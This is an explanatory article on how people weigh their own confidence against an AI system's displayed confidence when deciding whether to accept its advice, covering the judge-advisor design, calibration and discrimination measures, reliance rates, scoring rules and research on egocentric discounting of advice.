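# Human self-confidence and the confidence gap in following AI advice

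## The decision: two answers and two levels of confidence

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person decides whether to take it. Many such systems also display an estimated probability that the recommendation is correct. People have some sense of how likely their own answer is to be correct, too, and what they do with the advice depends on both levels of confidence. Researchers study how people compare the two, how well they know their own accuracy, and whether knowing it better would improve their decisions. Much of the method comes from older psychological research on advice between people. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 studies of that kind from 2006 to 2020. In a typical laboratory study, a participant gives an opinion, sees someone else's, and then revises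 their own.

### One case, step by step

Several research groups use the same task, in which participants guess whether a stranger earned more than $50,000 a year. The profiles come from 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. Each record lists 14 attributes and whether the person earned more than that amount, so every guess can be checked. Participants usually see eight attributes: age, education, type of employer, occupation, marital status, sex, race and weekly hours. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) includes a sample profile of a married white man of 50 who works 40 hours a week in a managerial job at a private employer.

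Suppose a participant looks at that profile and judges that the man in it earns over $50,000. This is her initial answer, given before she sees any advice. She then moves a slider to 65% to report her self-confidence, the probability she assigns to her answer being correct. With two options, the slider runs only from 50% to 100%. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, explained this range to participants by saying that anyone who thinks their answer is less than 50% likely to be correct should probably give the other one.

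The participant now sees the AI's answer, "under $50,000", and the figure 85%. The figure is the AI confidence, the probability the system displays that its answer is correct. (Zhang and colleagues showed it as a frequency, the number of times out of ten the AI is correct on similar people, because earlier work had found frequencies easier to understand than probabilities.) She alone then decides the final answer, either keeping "over" or changing to "under".

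Researchers call this sequence the judge-advisor system, citing a 1995 paper by Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley. The participant is the judge and the AI is the advisor. The sequence is now close to standard. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI at the right moments, and 20 of them collected an answer before showing the advice. Without that initial answer, researchers couldn't tell whether a participant whose final answer was "under" had changed her mind because of the AI or had thought so all along.

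The confidence gap is AI confidence minus self-confidence on the same case, here 85 − 65 = +20 points. If she had been 95% sure, the gap would have been −10. The gap compares how sure each party is of its own answer, and here the answers are opposite. She gives "over $50,000" a 65% chance and the AI's figure implies 15%, so they differ by 50 points on the probability of that answer. If the AI had agreed with her at 85% confidence, the gap would still have been +20, but she would have had no disagreement to resolve.

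### Calibration and discrimination

Stated confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. If someone is well calibrated, about 65% of the answers they give at 65% confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates a person's correct answers from their wrong ones, whatever its average level. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that people often confuse the two when interpreting data, although either can be present without the other.

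Suppose Anna and Ben each judge 100 profiles and get 65 right. Anna reports 65% confidence every time. She is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence is useless for telling which 35 answers are wrong. Ben reports 95% confidence on half the profiles and gets 40 of those 50 right. He reports 85% on the other half and gets 25 right. He is very poorly calibrated, since his confidence averages 90% and his accuracy is only 65%. But his confidence does help tell which answers are more likely to be right, because he is correct 80% of the time when he reports 95% and no better than chance when he reports 85%.

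One simple score for discrimination is average confidence on correct answers minus average confidence on wrong ones. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* uses this score among others. Anna scores zero. Ben scores only about 3 points because all his confidence ratings fall within a narrow range near the top of the scale, so a small difference can still be informative.

Ben's fault is easier to repair than Anna's. Someone with his record in hand could read his "95%" as 80% and his "85%" as 50%. Similarly, *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) says that developers can often correct an AI system's calibration after training by rescaling its scores, but that improving its discrimination typically requires changing the model or its training. Rescaling would not help Anna. If an AI disagrees with Ben, he has some reason to give up an 85% answer sooner than a 95% one,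 but Anna has no such ordering to use.

The word calibration also has a looser use. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* counts a participant as calibrated if she correctly believes she got 75% of the items right. Because her belief is about the whole set of answers, she could still be too sure on the hard items and not sure enough on the easy ones. A person deciding whether to accept or reject one piece of advice needs an estimate for that particular case.

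### What disagreements reveal

When the AI's answer matches a person's initial answer, the person nearly always keeps it, so the final answer doesn't show how they treat advice. The switch rate therefore covers only cases where the two answers differ and the person has to choose. It is the share of those cases in which the person changes to the AI's answer.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Our participant judges 40 profiles. The AI agrees with her on 28 of them (both are right on 23 and wrong on 5), and she keeps her answers. The other 12 go as follows.

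| Initial answer | AI's answer | What she does | Cases | Name for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Changes to the AI's answer | 3 | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Keeps her own | 4 | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Changes to the AI's answer | 2 | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keeps her own | 3 | Correct self-reliance |

Her switch rate is 5 out of 12, or 42%. Yet her final answers match the AI's on 33 of 40 profiles, or 83%, which makes it look as if she usually defers to the AI. Zhang and colleagues measured both and treated switching as the stricter sign of trust, since the agreement figure includes cases where a person's first answer already matched the AI's.

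A switch rate does not show whether she switched at the right moments. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right, but published rates use different denominators. Ma and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, take all the cases with wrong advice and count how many ended in a wrong final answer. On that formula our participant's over-reliance is 7 out of 10, or 70%, although in five of those seven cases she had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Counting only the cases where she initially disagreed with wrong advice gives 2 out of 5, or 40%. A formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides by all initial disagreements, which gives 2 out of 12, or 17%. Her under-reliance on the three corresponding formulas is 13%, 57% and 33%. All these rates describe the same 40 decisions, so anyone comparing rates across papers has to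 check the denominators first.

Researchers have not settled on one of these. Of the 22 experiments in that review, ten judged reliance by the final answer alone. Another ten followed a 2023 proposal by Max Schemmer and colleagues, which excludes cases where the person and the AI started with the same answer. The argument for Schemmer's version seems good to me...

since an answer that the participant already held is no evidence that she leaned on the AI.

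The practical aim behind these measures is complementary performance, which *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) defines as a joint outcome better than either the person or the AI achieves alone. On the 40 profiles, the participant's initial answers were right 28 times (70%) and the AI's 30 times (75%). Her final answers were right 29 times, so the advice helped her, but the pair still did worse than the AI alone. Copying the AI would have settled 7 of the 12 disagreements correctly, so she needed to get at least 8 right to beat it, and she got 6. Choosing correctly in every disagreement would have given her 35 right answers, the most she could reach. This maximum is above the AI's 30 because she was initially right in five cases where the AI was wrong. If a person and an AI make the same mistakes, choosing well between their answers cannot correct those mistakes. Zhang and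 colleagues offer this as a likely reason why a well-calibrated AI score did not raise accuracy in their study.

### What people do and what they ought to do

Experiments can show what makes people follow advice, and self-confidence is clearly one factor. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who were more confident in their initial answer were less likely to adopt the AI's. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) links heavier use of advice to both lower confidence in oneself and higher confidence in the AI.

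The other question is when people ought to follow advice, which observing their behaviour can't answer without a standard for judging it. A participant who switches because she feels unsure is behaving sensibly if her answers in that state are usually wrong, but not if they are usually right. Kämmer and colleagues list developing such standards among the open tasks for research on advice.

Researchers label a decision as over-reliance or under-reliance with hindsight, according to whether the AI turned out to be right. Suppose the AI is right in 85% of disagreements like the one over the manager's income. Switching to its answer is then the better bet, but about 15 times in 100 it will produce a wrong answer that counts as over-reliance. Some studies look at behaviour instead, and call reliance appropriate if people follow the AI more when its confidence is higher. Ma and colleagues object,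 in the 2024 paper, that reliance can pass this test without any improvement in final accuracy. Neither kind of measure shows whether a particular choice was reasonable given what the person knew at the time.

### Why a calibrated AI score does not settle the choice

Suppose the AI's score is perfectly calibrated, so that exactly 85% of the answers it displays at 85% are right. To decide whether to take the AI's answer, the participant also needs to know how likely she is to be right herself. In their 2023 paper, Ma and colleagues considered designs that encourage doubt whenever the AI's confidence is low, and asked what happens if the person's chance of being right is even lower. An answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth taking if the person's own chance is 52%.

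Li and Steyvers formalize the comparison. For a person with a given accuracy, the switch point is the AI score at which the AI is as likely to be right as she is. She does best to keep her own answer below that score and take the AI's above it. With a perfectly calibrated AI, the switch point equals her own accuracy. But the model assumes that she knows her accuracy, and Li and Steyvers acknowledge that real people are not such ideal observers. Someone who believes she is right 65% of the time, but is actually right 80% of the time, will give up the better answer whenever the AI shows a score between 65% and 80%. Someone who believes she is right 90% of the time, but is actually right 65% of the time, will keep the worse answer whenever the score is between 65% and 90%, including the 85% in the income case. Improving the AI's score can't fix either error, because both come from the person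 misjudging her own accuracy.

Even if both parties are calibrated, their stated figures of 65% and 85% cannot both be their chances of being right when they disagree. With two options, exactly one party is then right, so their chances must add up to 100%, but these figures add up to 150%. This can happen without either party being dishonest. The AI's 85% is an average over every case in which it displays that score, and the person may agree with it in most of those cases.

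Suppose the AI answers "under" at 85% on 200 profiles and is right on 170. The participant agrees on 150 of them and says "over", at 65%, on the other 50. The AI might be right on 148 of the agreements and 22 of the disagreements. She is then right on 28 of the 50 disagreements and should generally keep her own answer. But the AI could equally be right on 130 of the agreements and 40 of the disagreements, in which case she should generally switch. The AI's score is perfectly calibrated in both cases, and she sees the same information on the screen.

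Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove a stronger result of this kind. They consider people who follow a sensible-looking rule, under which the final answer never moves from "over" to "under" when the person or the AI becomes more confident that the man earns over $50,000 and nothing else changes. They show that there are infinitely many situations in which the AI's score is perfectly calibrated, the person's own confidence rises with the actual chance that he earns over $50,000, and every rule of this form still falls short of the best possible decisions. This can happen because a score that is right on average over all levels of the person's confidence can be misleading at a particular level, for instance when she has noticed something that the AI has no data on. The theorem does not establish how common such situations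 are.

Their remedy is a property they call human-alignment. Roughly, the chance that the man earns over $50,000 should never fall as the AI's and the person's confidence in "over" rise. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the AI's score separately at each level of the person's confidence, which requires asking her how confident she is before she sees the advice. A follow-up, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), shows in theory that perfect alignment also lets people learn the best decision rule more efficiently.

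## How experiments measure a person's confidence

The participant who put 65% on her guess about the manager's income answered first and then gave her confidence as a percentage. Researchers who use a different order or scale still call the result confidence, but they measure something slightly different. Asking people how confident they are sometimes also changes how well they do the task.

### Sliders, ratings and bets

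A slider from 50% to 100% records confidence as a probability, which is needed to measure both calibration and the confidence gap. But people who are purely guessing can set the slider too high and not too low, so careless use alone makes them look a little overconfident. And someone who realises just after clicking that she picked the wrong answer can't report this, because the scale stops at 50%. Participants did report some of their own errors in *Confidence in action*, an experiment on how people judge the accuracy of their decisions and key presses.

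Other studies collect the answer and the confidence in a single response. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022) used a continuous bar that ran from "Definitely" one answer to "Definitely" the other. The advice had a position on the same bar, so the researchers could calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the initial distance to it. Suppose the bar runs from −100 to +100, a participant starts at +20, the advice is at +80, and she ends at +50. Her weight of advice is 0.5, but a switch rate would leave this case out because she and the advice favoured the same answer throughout.

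In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) had 121 people predict share price movements on a bar from −100 to 100 and took the distance from zero as self-confidence. This distance isn't a probability, since participants weren't told that halfway towards "Definitely" means 75%. They called an answer "high confidence" if its distance exceeded the sample's median, so the term only means surer than about half the answers in the sample. If every participant had been close to guessing, roughly half of the answers would still have counted as high confidence.

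Verbal and five-point ratings don't require people to think in percentages, and they are good enough for ranking answers by confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* used a five-point scale to link confidence to lower adoption of the AI's answer, with only 206 disagreements from 27 people. But researchers can't subtract a rating of 4 out of 5 from an AI's confidence of 85%. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) faced this problem in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* when they compared participants' confidence with the AI's. Participants submitted each answer with a button marked low, medium or high confidence, and the researchers divided the AI's probabilities at 0.33 and 0.66 to give it the same three labels. However, a participant's "medium" could still correspond to being right half the time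 or four times in five.

People also differ in how readily they give high ratings on any confidence scale. *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency* avoids this problem by having participants make two decisions and then choose the one they think is more likely to be right. This method tests whether people can tell their better answers from their worse ones, but not whether they are overconfident in both.

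What a confidence rating measures depends on when people give it, as well as on the scale. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, their confidence in decisions they had made with AI advice. The average was about 5.9 when the system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Ratings given after AI advice partly reflect the AI, so they can't be used to measure people's self-confidence in their initial answers. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), which studies how an AI's confidence influences people's own, first measured each participant's baseline confidence over 40 cases that they judged individually.

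In post-decision wagering, people stake something on the answer they have just given, which gives them a reason to take the question seriously. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019), a review of how measuring people's self-monitoring affects their performance, mentions this method as a more "objective" alternative to ratings. However, the size of a stake also depends on willingness to take risks. At even odds, anyone who is more than 50% sure and cares only about average winnings should stake everything, so a small stake from someone who is 80% sure reflects caution rather than doubt.

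A choice between two gambles with the same prize avoids this. Suppose the participant would rather win £1 if her answer is right than hold a lottery ticket with a 60% chance of £1, but would give up her answer for a 70% ticket. Her confidence then lies between 60% and 70%, however she feels about risk. The drawback is that this takes several choices per case. (Ma and colleagues use betting for a different purpose, to improve people's calibration.)

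Some researchers measure confidence in the whole task instead of in each case. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, participants rated beforehand how confident they were in their own planning and in the AI's. The researchers related these ratings to the similarity between the AI's advice and each participant's final answer. This method suits written answers, which don't involve a choice such as "over" or "under" that participants could rate with a percentage. But it can't show whether people rely on advice in the cases where they are likely to be wrong.

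Before a task, people can judge their performance only from general beliefs about their ability, but afterwards they can also draw on how the items went. Double and Birney report that overall ratings usually agree well with ratings of single items but show less overconfidence. In one experiment they describe, people who had rated every item judged their overall performance less accurately at the end than people who had not. In a study that collects both kinds of rating, asking people to rate each item may therefore make their final overall ratings less accurate.

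### Paying for honest reports

An ordinary slider doesn't penalize participants for exaggerating their confidence, even when they are paid for right answers. Takayanagi and colleagues offered £2 for accuracy above 85%, which rewarded good predictions but gave participants no reason to be careful about how far from zero they put the slider.

The most obvious way to pay participants for reporting their confidence encourages them to overstate it. Suppose a participant earns one penny for each percentage point she gave to the answer that turns out to be correct. If she is 65% sure and reports 65%, she gets 65p with probability 0.65 and 35p otherwise, an average of 54.5p. If she reports 100% instead, she averages 65p. Vodrahalli and colleagues paid a bonus based on participants' averaged judgments. If such a bonus rises linearly with the slider's position, it rewards participants for moving the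 slider to the ends of the bar.

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula that gives people their highest expected payment when they report what they actually believe. A common example is the quadratic rule, which pays a participant 1 − (1 − *r*)² pounds when she is right and 1 − *r*² pounds when she is wrong, where *r* is her reported confidence as a decimal. Someone who is 65% sure has an expected payment of about 77p if she reports 65%, compared with 75p if she reports 50% and 71p if she reports 90%.

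| She reports | Payment if right | Payment if wrong | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75p | 75p | 75p |
| 65% | 87.75p | 57.75p | 77.25p |
| 95% | 99.75p | 9.75p | 68.25p |

Misreporting reduces a person's expected payment by the square of the gap between her report and her belief. Overstating by 30 points costs her 9p on average, and overstating by 10 points costs only 1p. So the rule discourages large exaggerations but gives people little reason to choose carefully between 65% and 75%. Reporting 50% also guarantees 75p, which may tempt someone who dislikes risk. No payment rule can make a person report what she doesn't know. If she believes she is 90% likely to be right, she will report 90%, even if her actual accuracy is 65%.

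### Expected calibration error and its noise

Once they have a set of reports, researchers need to summarise how far off they were. Ma and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, use expected calibration error (ECE). They sort a person's *N* answers into *M* bins by stated confidence, and for each bin they compare the share of answers that were correct with the average confidence:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert acc_m - conf_m \rvert$$

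Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin *m*, $acc_m$ is the share of them that are correct, and $conf_m$ is their average confidence. Ben got 40 of 50 answers right at 95% confidence and 25 of 50 right at 85%, so the gaps between his confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.35. Each bin holds half his answers, so his ECE is 0.25. Anna is perfectly calibrated, so her ECE is zero.

ECE is seriously flawed when there are few answers, because it cannot be negative and so chance can only raise a perfectly calibrated person's score. For example, someone who is right 75% of the time when she says 75% might give four such answers. She has a 42% chance of getting exactly three right, which makes the gap between her confidence and her accuracy zero. Getting all four right (32%) or only two right (21%) produces a gap of 0.25. One right (5%) gives 0.50, and none right (0.4%) gives 0.75. The average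 gap is about 0.16. With 100 answers at 75%, it is about 0.03.

Takayanagi and colleagues gave each participant 20 cases but did not calculate expected calibration error (ECE). A perfectly calibrated person who spread 20 answers evenly over bins at 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% would have an ECE of about 0.16 on average, by chance. Averaging over hundreds of such people doesn't reduce this, because chance raises everyone's ECE above zero. An ECE of 0.16 from 20 answers therefore doesn't show that people misjudge themselves by 16 points.

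The size of this error also depends on how people use the scale. Someone who is just as well calibrated but reports 75% confidence in all 20 answers has an expected ECE of only 0.08. So an intervention that persuaded people to stop varying their confidence could cut ECE without teaching them anything. Comparing groups with equal numbers of cases removes some of the problem, but not the part caused by how people use the scale. A better benchmark is the ECE that chance alone would produce if each person's actual reports were perfectly calibrated, which can be calculated by simulation.

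Pooling everyone's answers before calculating expected calibration error (ECE) reduces noise, but it can hide individual miscalibration. If two people answer the same number of questions with 75% confidence, and one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their pooled answers look perfectly calibrated.

### Brier score and discrimination

The Brier score, which Ma and colleagues list among the alternatives, needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. It is the quadratic payment rule turned into a penalty. A small sample still makes the Brier score unreliable, but does not systematically inflate it the way it inflates ECE.

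One measure of discrimination is the probability that a person's confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Confidence ratings assigned at random would score 50% on average. The table shows all three measures for Anna, for Ben, and for Ben with his confidence rescaled to match his record.

| | ECE | Brier score | Discrimination |
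|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0.228 | 50% |
| Ben | 0.25 | 0.278 | 66% |
| Ben, rescaled | 0 | 0.205 | 66% |

Anna has the best possible ECE. Her Brier score is also better than Ben's at first, but worse once his numbers are rescaled, because the Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It also improves when a person simply gets more answers right, so it can't be used alone to compare self-knowledge between people of different ability. Rahnev (2024) reviews measures of metacognitive ability (the ability to evaluate one's own decisions) and defines that ability in terms of discrimination.

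Two groups can differ in average confidence but be about equally good at telling which of their answers to doubt. *Diminished reactivity effect of confidence rating on perceptual decision-making in depression* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 94 patients with major depression and 97 healthy people. The patients' confidence averaged about 2.8 on a four-point scale, against 3.1 for the healthy group. The groups were almost identical on meta-d′, another measure of discrimination, at 1.14 and 1.12. The patients' disadvantage in deciding when to take advice is therefore much smaller than their average confidence suggests.

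### What asking for confidence changes

All these scores rely on the assumption that asking people how confident they are doesn't change how they perform. When it does, psychologists call the effect reactivity. Double and Birney describe two of their own experiments with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test in which people complete visual patterns. In the first, students who rated their confidence after each item did better than students who didn't. In the second, with older adults, rating confidence helped people who were already confident in their reasoning and hurt those who weren't, even after controlling for ability. Their explanation is that the question draws attention to what people already believe about themselves.

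The wording of the rating question also matters. In a later experiment from the review, a similar effect appeared even when people rated how confident they were that two squares had the same colour, which had nothing to do with the test. The effect weakened when the researchers replaced "confident" with "likely". Other studies in the review found no reactivity on general knowledge questions, and among industry managers, confidence ratings were associated with better results on easy items and worse results on hard ones. Opposite effects can also cancel out in a group average, so equal averages with and without ratings do not prove that the ratings had no effect.

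Asking for the answer and the confidence in a single response may make people less accurate. In *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making* (Double and Birney, 2024), participants saw two squares of dots for 160 milliseconds and judged which had more. In one experiment, they were right 79.2% of the time when they only chose left or right, and 79.8% when they rated their confidence afterwards. When they had to choose among "definitely left", "maybe left", "maybe right" and "definitely right", accuracy fell to 71.3%. The loss disappeared in another experiment when the buttons appeared 4.5 seconds after the dots, by which time people had probably made up their minds. This suggests that accuracy fell because people were judging their confidence while deciding, not because they had four buttons.

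These were brief perceptual judgments, and no study cited here shows that a bar from "Definitely A" to "Definitely B" is equally harmful when people judge a census profile that stays on the screen. Still, the result favours collecting the answer before the confidence rating, although asking for the rating can still affect accuracy. In the depression study by Zhang and colleagues, people judged which of two colours covered more area. In some blocks they rated their confidence after answering, and in the others they pressed a number the computer had picked, to keep the amount of key-pressing the same. Rating confidence raised the healthy group's accuracy from 72.0% to 74.9% but made no significant difference for the patients.

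A change in initial accuracy matters for research on advice because it changes how often a person should defer. The ratings could also change how people treat the advice. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suggest that having to rate confidence made their participants deliberate, and that this helped them rely on the AI close to optimally. That is plausible, but every participant rated their confidence, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the ratings from the effect of an easy task with feedback after every image. Double and Birney recommend running experiments both with and without the ratings, which would isolate the ratings' effect.

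### Committing to an answer first

Asking people for an initial answer makes them think about the case before they see the AI's view, which should reduce over-reliance, but it also gives them a position to defend, which could increase under-reliance. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues cite earlier evidence that independent assessment reduces over-reliance. But they call the procedure "somewhat artificial" because AI assistants at work usually show their advice straight away, partly to save time.

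Their group later tested both arrangements with the same kind of noisy images and three AI systems of increasing accuracy. Participants who answered first were 56%, 61% and 65% accurate with the three systems. Those who saw the advice together with the image were 57%, 62% and 68% accurate, and there was no evidence of a difference between the arrangements. However, the setting was favourable, because people who judge everyday images with constant feedback can quickly learn how far to trust the AI and themselves. Accuracy could also be equal because one arrangement led to fewer mistakes of one kind and more of the other. The evidence that committing to an answer first changes reliance is therefore mixed, which is awkward for a field where collecting an answer first is nearly standard.

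### Inferring confidence that nobody reported

When the advice appears immediately, researchers see only the final answer. If the person also judges some cases without help, researchers can use those to estimate what she would have said alone on the others. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues switched the AI off for 64 of their 256 images and proposed a model that would use those trials to predict a participant's unaided answer and confidence on the rest.

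The reasoning goes like this. The unaided trials show how able each participant is and how hard each image is, which together give a probability θ that she would have been right on a particular image. Let α be the probability that she switches when her own answer would have differed from the AI's. When the AI is right, she can end up right in two ways, by getting there herself or by starting out wrong and switching:

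$$P(\text{final answer right}) = \theta + (1-\theta)\,\alpha$$

Suppose a participant would be right alone on 60% of the images where the AI is right, and her final answers are right on 80% of them. If α is the share of the mistakes she would have made alone that she avoids by switching to the AI's answer, then 0.80 = 0.60 + 0.40α, so α is 0.5. She agrees with the AI on 80% of these images, but she switches on only half of those where her own answer would have been different.

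The unaided trials also show how her confidence ratings vary with her chance of being right. The model can therefore estimate whether her confidence on an aided image would probably have been low, medium or high, and fit a separate α for each level. The pattern in the fitted values resembled the switch rates of people who had answered first, which were higher when the person was unsure and the AI was not. But the model estimates what someone of her ability would typically think of a similar image, so it misses anything unusual she noticed in this one.

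Predicting confidence without any unaided answers is harder. Takayanagi and colleagues trained simple models on personal traits and features of the text. The models classified self-confidence as high or low with 67% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. An error rate of one in three is poor for judging whether a particular person is overconfident. *Mix and Match* takes on an easier task, inferring patterns of reliance from limited data on people's AI-assisted decisions. It treats the population as a mixture of several types of decision-maker.

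Response times are another clue to confidence, and measuring them takes no extra effort from participants. In *Confidence in action*, slower responses came before lower confidence ratings, and correct responses were faster than incorrect ones. But errors that participants reported were faster than errors they did not report, so a very quick answer can also be a slip that the person immediately notices.

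A slow answer is also ambiguous. In the depression study, Zhang and colleagues fitted a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a process of accumulating evidence until it reaches a threshold. People take longer if evidence accumulates slowly or if they set a higher threshold. Having to rate their confidence raised the threshold in both groups, so they took longer because they required more evidence before answering. An AI system that treated every pause as self-doubt would misjudge these people and might press its advice on someone who was only being careful.

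## Why people give their own opinion extra weight

When people see someone else's estimate and revise their own, they usually move towards the advice, but not as far as its accuracy would justify. Psychologists call this egocentric discounting. Self-confidence explains part of it. Most of the evidence comes from numerical estimates, because someone who is estimating a number can accept part of the advice, and researchers can measure how large a part. (With a choice such as "over" or "under", she can only keep her answer or switch.)

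### Weight of advice

Researchers calculate the weight of advice from three numbers:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Suppose a participant first estimates 100, the adviser estimates 140, and she settles on 112. She has moved 12 of the 40 units between her estimate and the advice, so her weight of advice is 0.30. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 0.5 means she averaged the two estimates, and 1 means she adopted the advice.

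The formula is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, and it is erratic when the two are close. If the advice is 2 units from the initial estimate, someone who moves 1 unit toward it gets a weight of 0.5. The weight falls below 0 or rises above 1 if the final estimate lies outside the range between the initial estimate and the advice, but this is rare. In the first experiment in Yaniv's (2004) *Receiving Other People's Advice*, over 95% of final estimates fell within that range.

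A low weight of advice doesn't always mean that the person rejected the advice. *Context of advice*, a thesis chapter that reviews this research, describes a 2013 study by Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues in which advice close to a person's initial estimate left the estimate unchanged but made her more confident in it. Her weight of advice would still be zero.

### How much weight advice deserves

Whether 0.30 is too low depends on how accurate the two parties are. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, derive the best weight for a simple situation. Both estimates are unbiased, so neither party tends to guess too high or too low, and they are independent, so knowing one party's error doesn't help to predict the other's. If the errors also follow a normal distribution, each estimate should get weight in proportion to its precision, which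 is one divided by the variance of its errors. This gives

$$\text{best weight of advice} = \frac{\sigma_J^2}{\sigma_J^2 + \sigma_A^2}$$

where $\sigma_J$ is the typical error (the standard deviation) of the person, or judge, and $\sigma_A$ is the adviser's. If the person's typical error is 20 and the adviser's is 10, the best weight is 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8. Her final estimate should be 100 + 0.8 × 40 = 132. The adviser is twice as accurate but deserves four times the weight, because the formula uses squared errors.

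The formula comes from choosing the weight *w* that minimizes the variance of the combined estimate, $(1-w)^2\sigma_J^2 + w^2\sigma_A^2$. The table shows how much accuracy she would lose with other weights.

| Weight of advice | Final estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignoring the advice) | 100 | 20.0 |
| 0.3 | 112 | 14.3 |
| 0.5 (averaging) | 120 | 11.2 |
| 0.8 (the best weight) | 132 | 8.9 |
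| 1 (adopting the advice) | 140 | 10.0 |

If a person gives her own estimate the best weight, the combined estimate is more accurate than the adviser's alone, because their errors partly cancel out. Even a much less accurate person can improve on the adviser's estimate this way, provided her errors are independent of the adviser's.

When a person's own estimate and the advice are equally accurate, the best weight for each is 0.5, which means averaging them. If one is less accurate, averaging still beats the better estimate as long as the worse one's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the better one's. In the example the ratio is 2, so adopting the advice is slightly better than averaging.

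The best weight depends a good deal on whether the two parties' errors are independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the advice in this example would rise from 0.8 to 1, and her own estimate would add nothing. Two equally accurate parties should still average their estimates if their errors are correlated, but they gain less from doing so.

To use the formula, a person has to know how accurate she is relative to the adviser. Bednarik and Schultze also work out what happens when she gets this wrong. If she thinks she and the adviser are equally accurate, she will average the two estimates, and her typical error will be 11.2 instead of 8.9. To arrive at 112 with the formula, she would have to believe that the adviser's typical error was about one and a half times her own, when it is actually half.

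### The early experiments

In 1997, Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer found that people who had learned to make predictions from a set of cues moved only 20% to 30% of the way towards an adviser's estimate. Later averages have been similar, and Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) put the usual mean weight on advice at 0.2 to 0.3.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, measured the weight of advice in three studies and asked people in a fourth how much they would pay for it. Participants estimated the dates of historical events. They gave more weight to good advisers than to poor ones, but they discounted both. They discounted advice even in a study that showed them the correct answer after every question, which let them track the advisers' accuracy and their own. They also formed opinions of advisers quickly and revised them unevenly, which led Yaniv and Kleinberger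 to suggest that an adviser can lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

In the first experiment of Yaniv's 2004 paper, which used a similar task, 30 students estimated the dates of 15 events from the last 300 years, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They then saw each question again, with their own estimate and another student's, which a computer had picked at random from a pool of 50. Yaniv paid them one shekel (about $0.30 at the time) for every final estimate that was more accurate than average, so they had a reason to use the advice well.

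The mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. This low weight was not justified, because the advisers came from the same population as the participants and their estimates were off by 49.6 years on average, compared with 56.1 for the participants. Yaniv also used the true dates to calculate the best weight for each answer, and these weights averaged 0.44.

Even so, the advice reduced the average error from 56.2 years to 44.8, or by about 20%. Yaniv estimated that adding 0.17 to every weight would have improved accuracy by only another 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. The formula for combined errors shows why the loss was small. For two equally accurate people with independent errors, giving the advice a weight of 0.27 reduces the typical error by 22%, and the best weight of 0.5 reduces it by 29%. Someone who discounts a peer's advice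 this much therefore still gets about three-quarters of the possible benefit. Discounting an adviser who is far more accurate reduces accuracy much more, as the table above shows.

Yaniv split the students by the accuracy of their initial estimates. The more accurate half gave advice a weight of 0.20, and the less accurate half gave it 0.33. The more accurate students were right to give advice less weight, but both groups gave it too little. If average errors stand in for typical errors, the precision formula gives weights of 0.47 and 0.64, so each group used about half the weight it should have. This resembles the difference between discrimination and calibration. People had some idea of whether they were likely to be right, but behaved as though they were more accurate than they were. Yaniv makes the same comparison with research on confidence ratings, where people are overconfident overall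 but less confident about harder questions.

In two further experiments, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from the participant's own estimate. In the second (48 people), a computer chose the advice from a pool of real estimates. In the third (76 people), it made up the advice by raising or lowering the participant's estimate by a fixed number of years.

| Mean weight of advice | Near | Intermediate | Far |
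|---|---|---|---|
| Real estimates, more accurate half | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Real estimates, less accurate half | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Made-up advice, more accurate half | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
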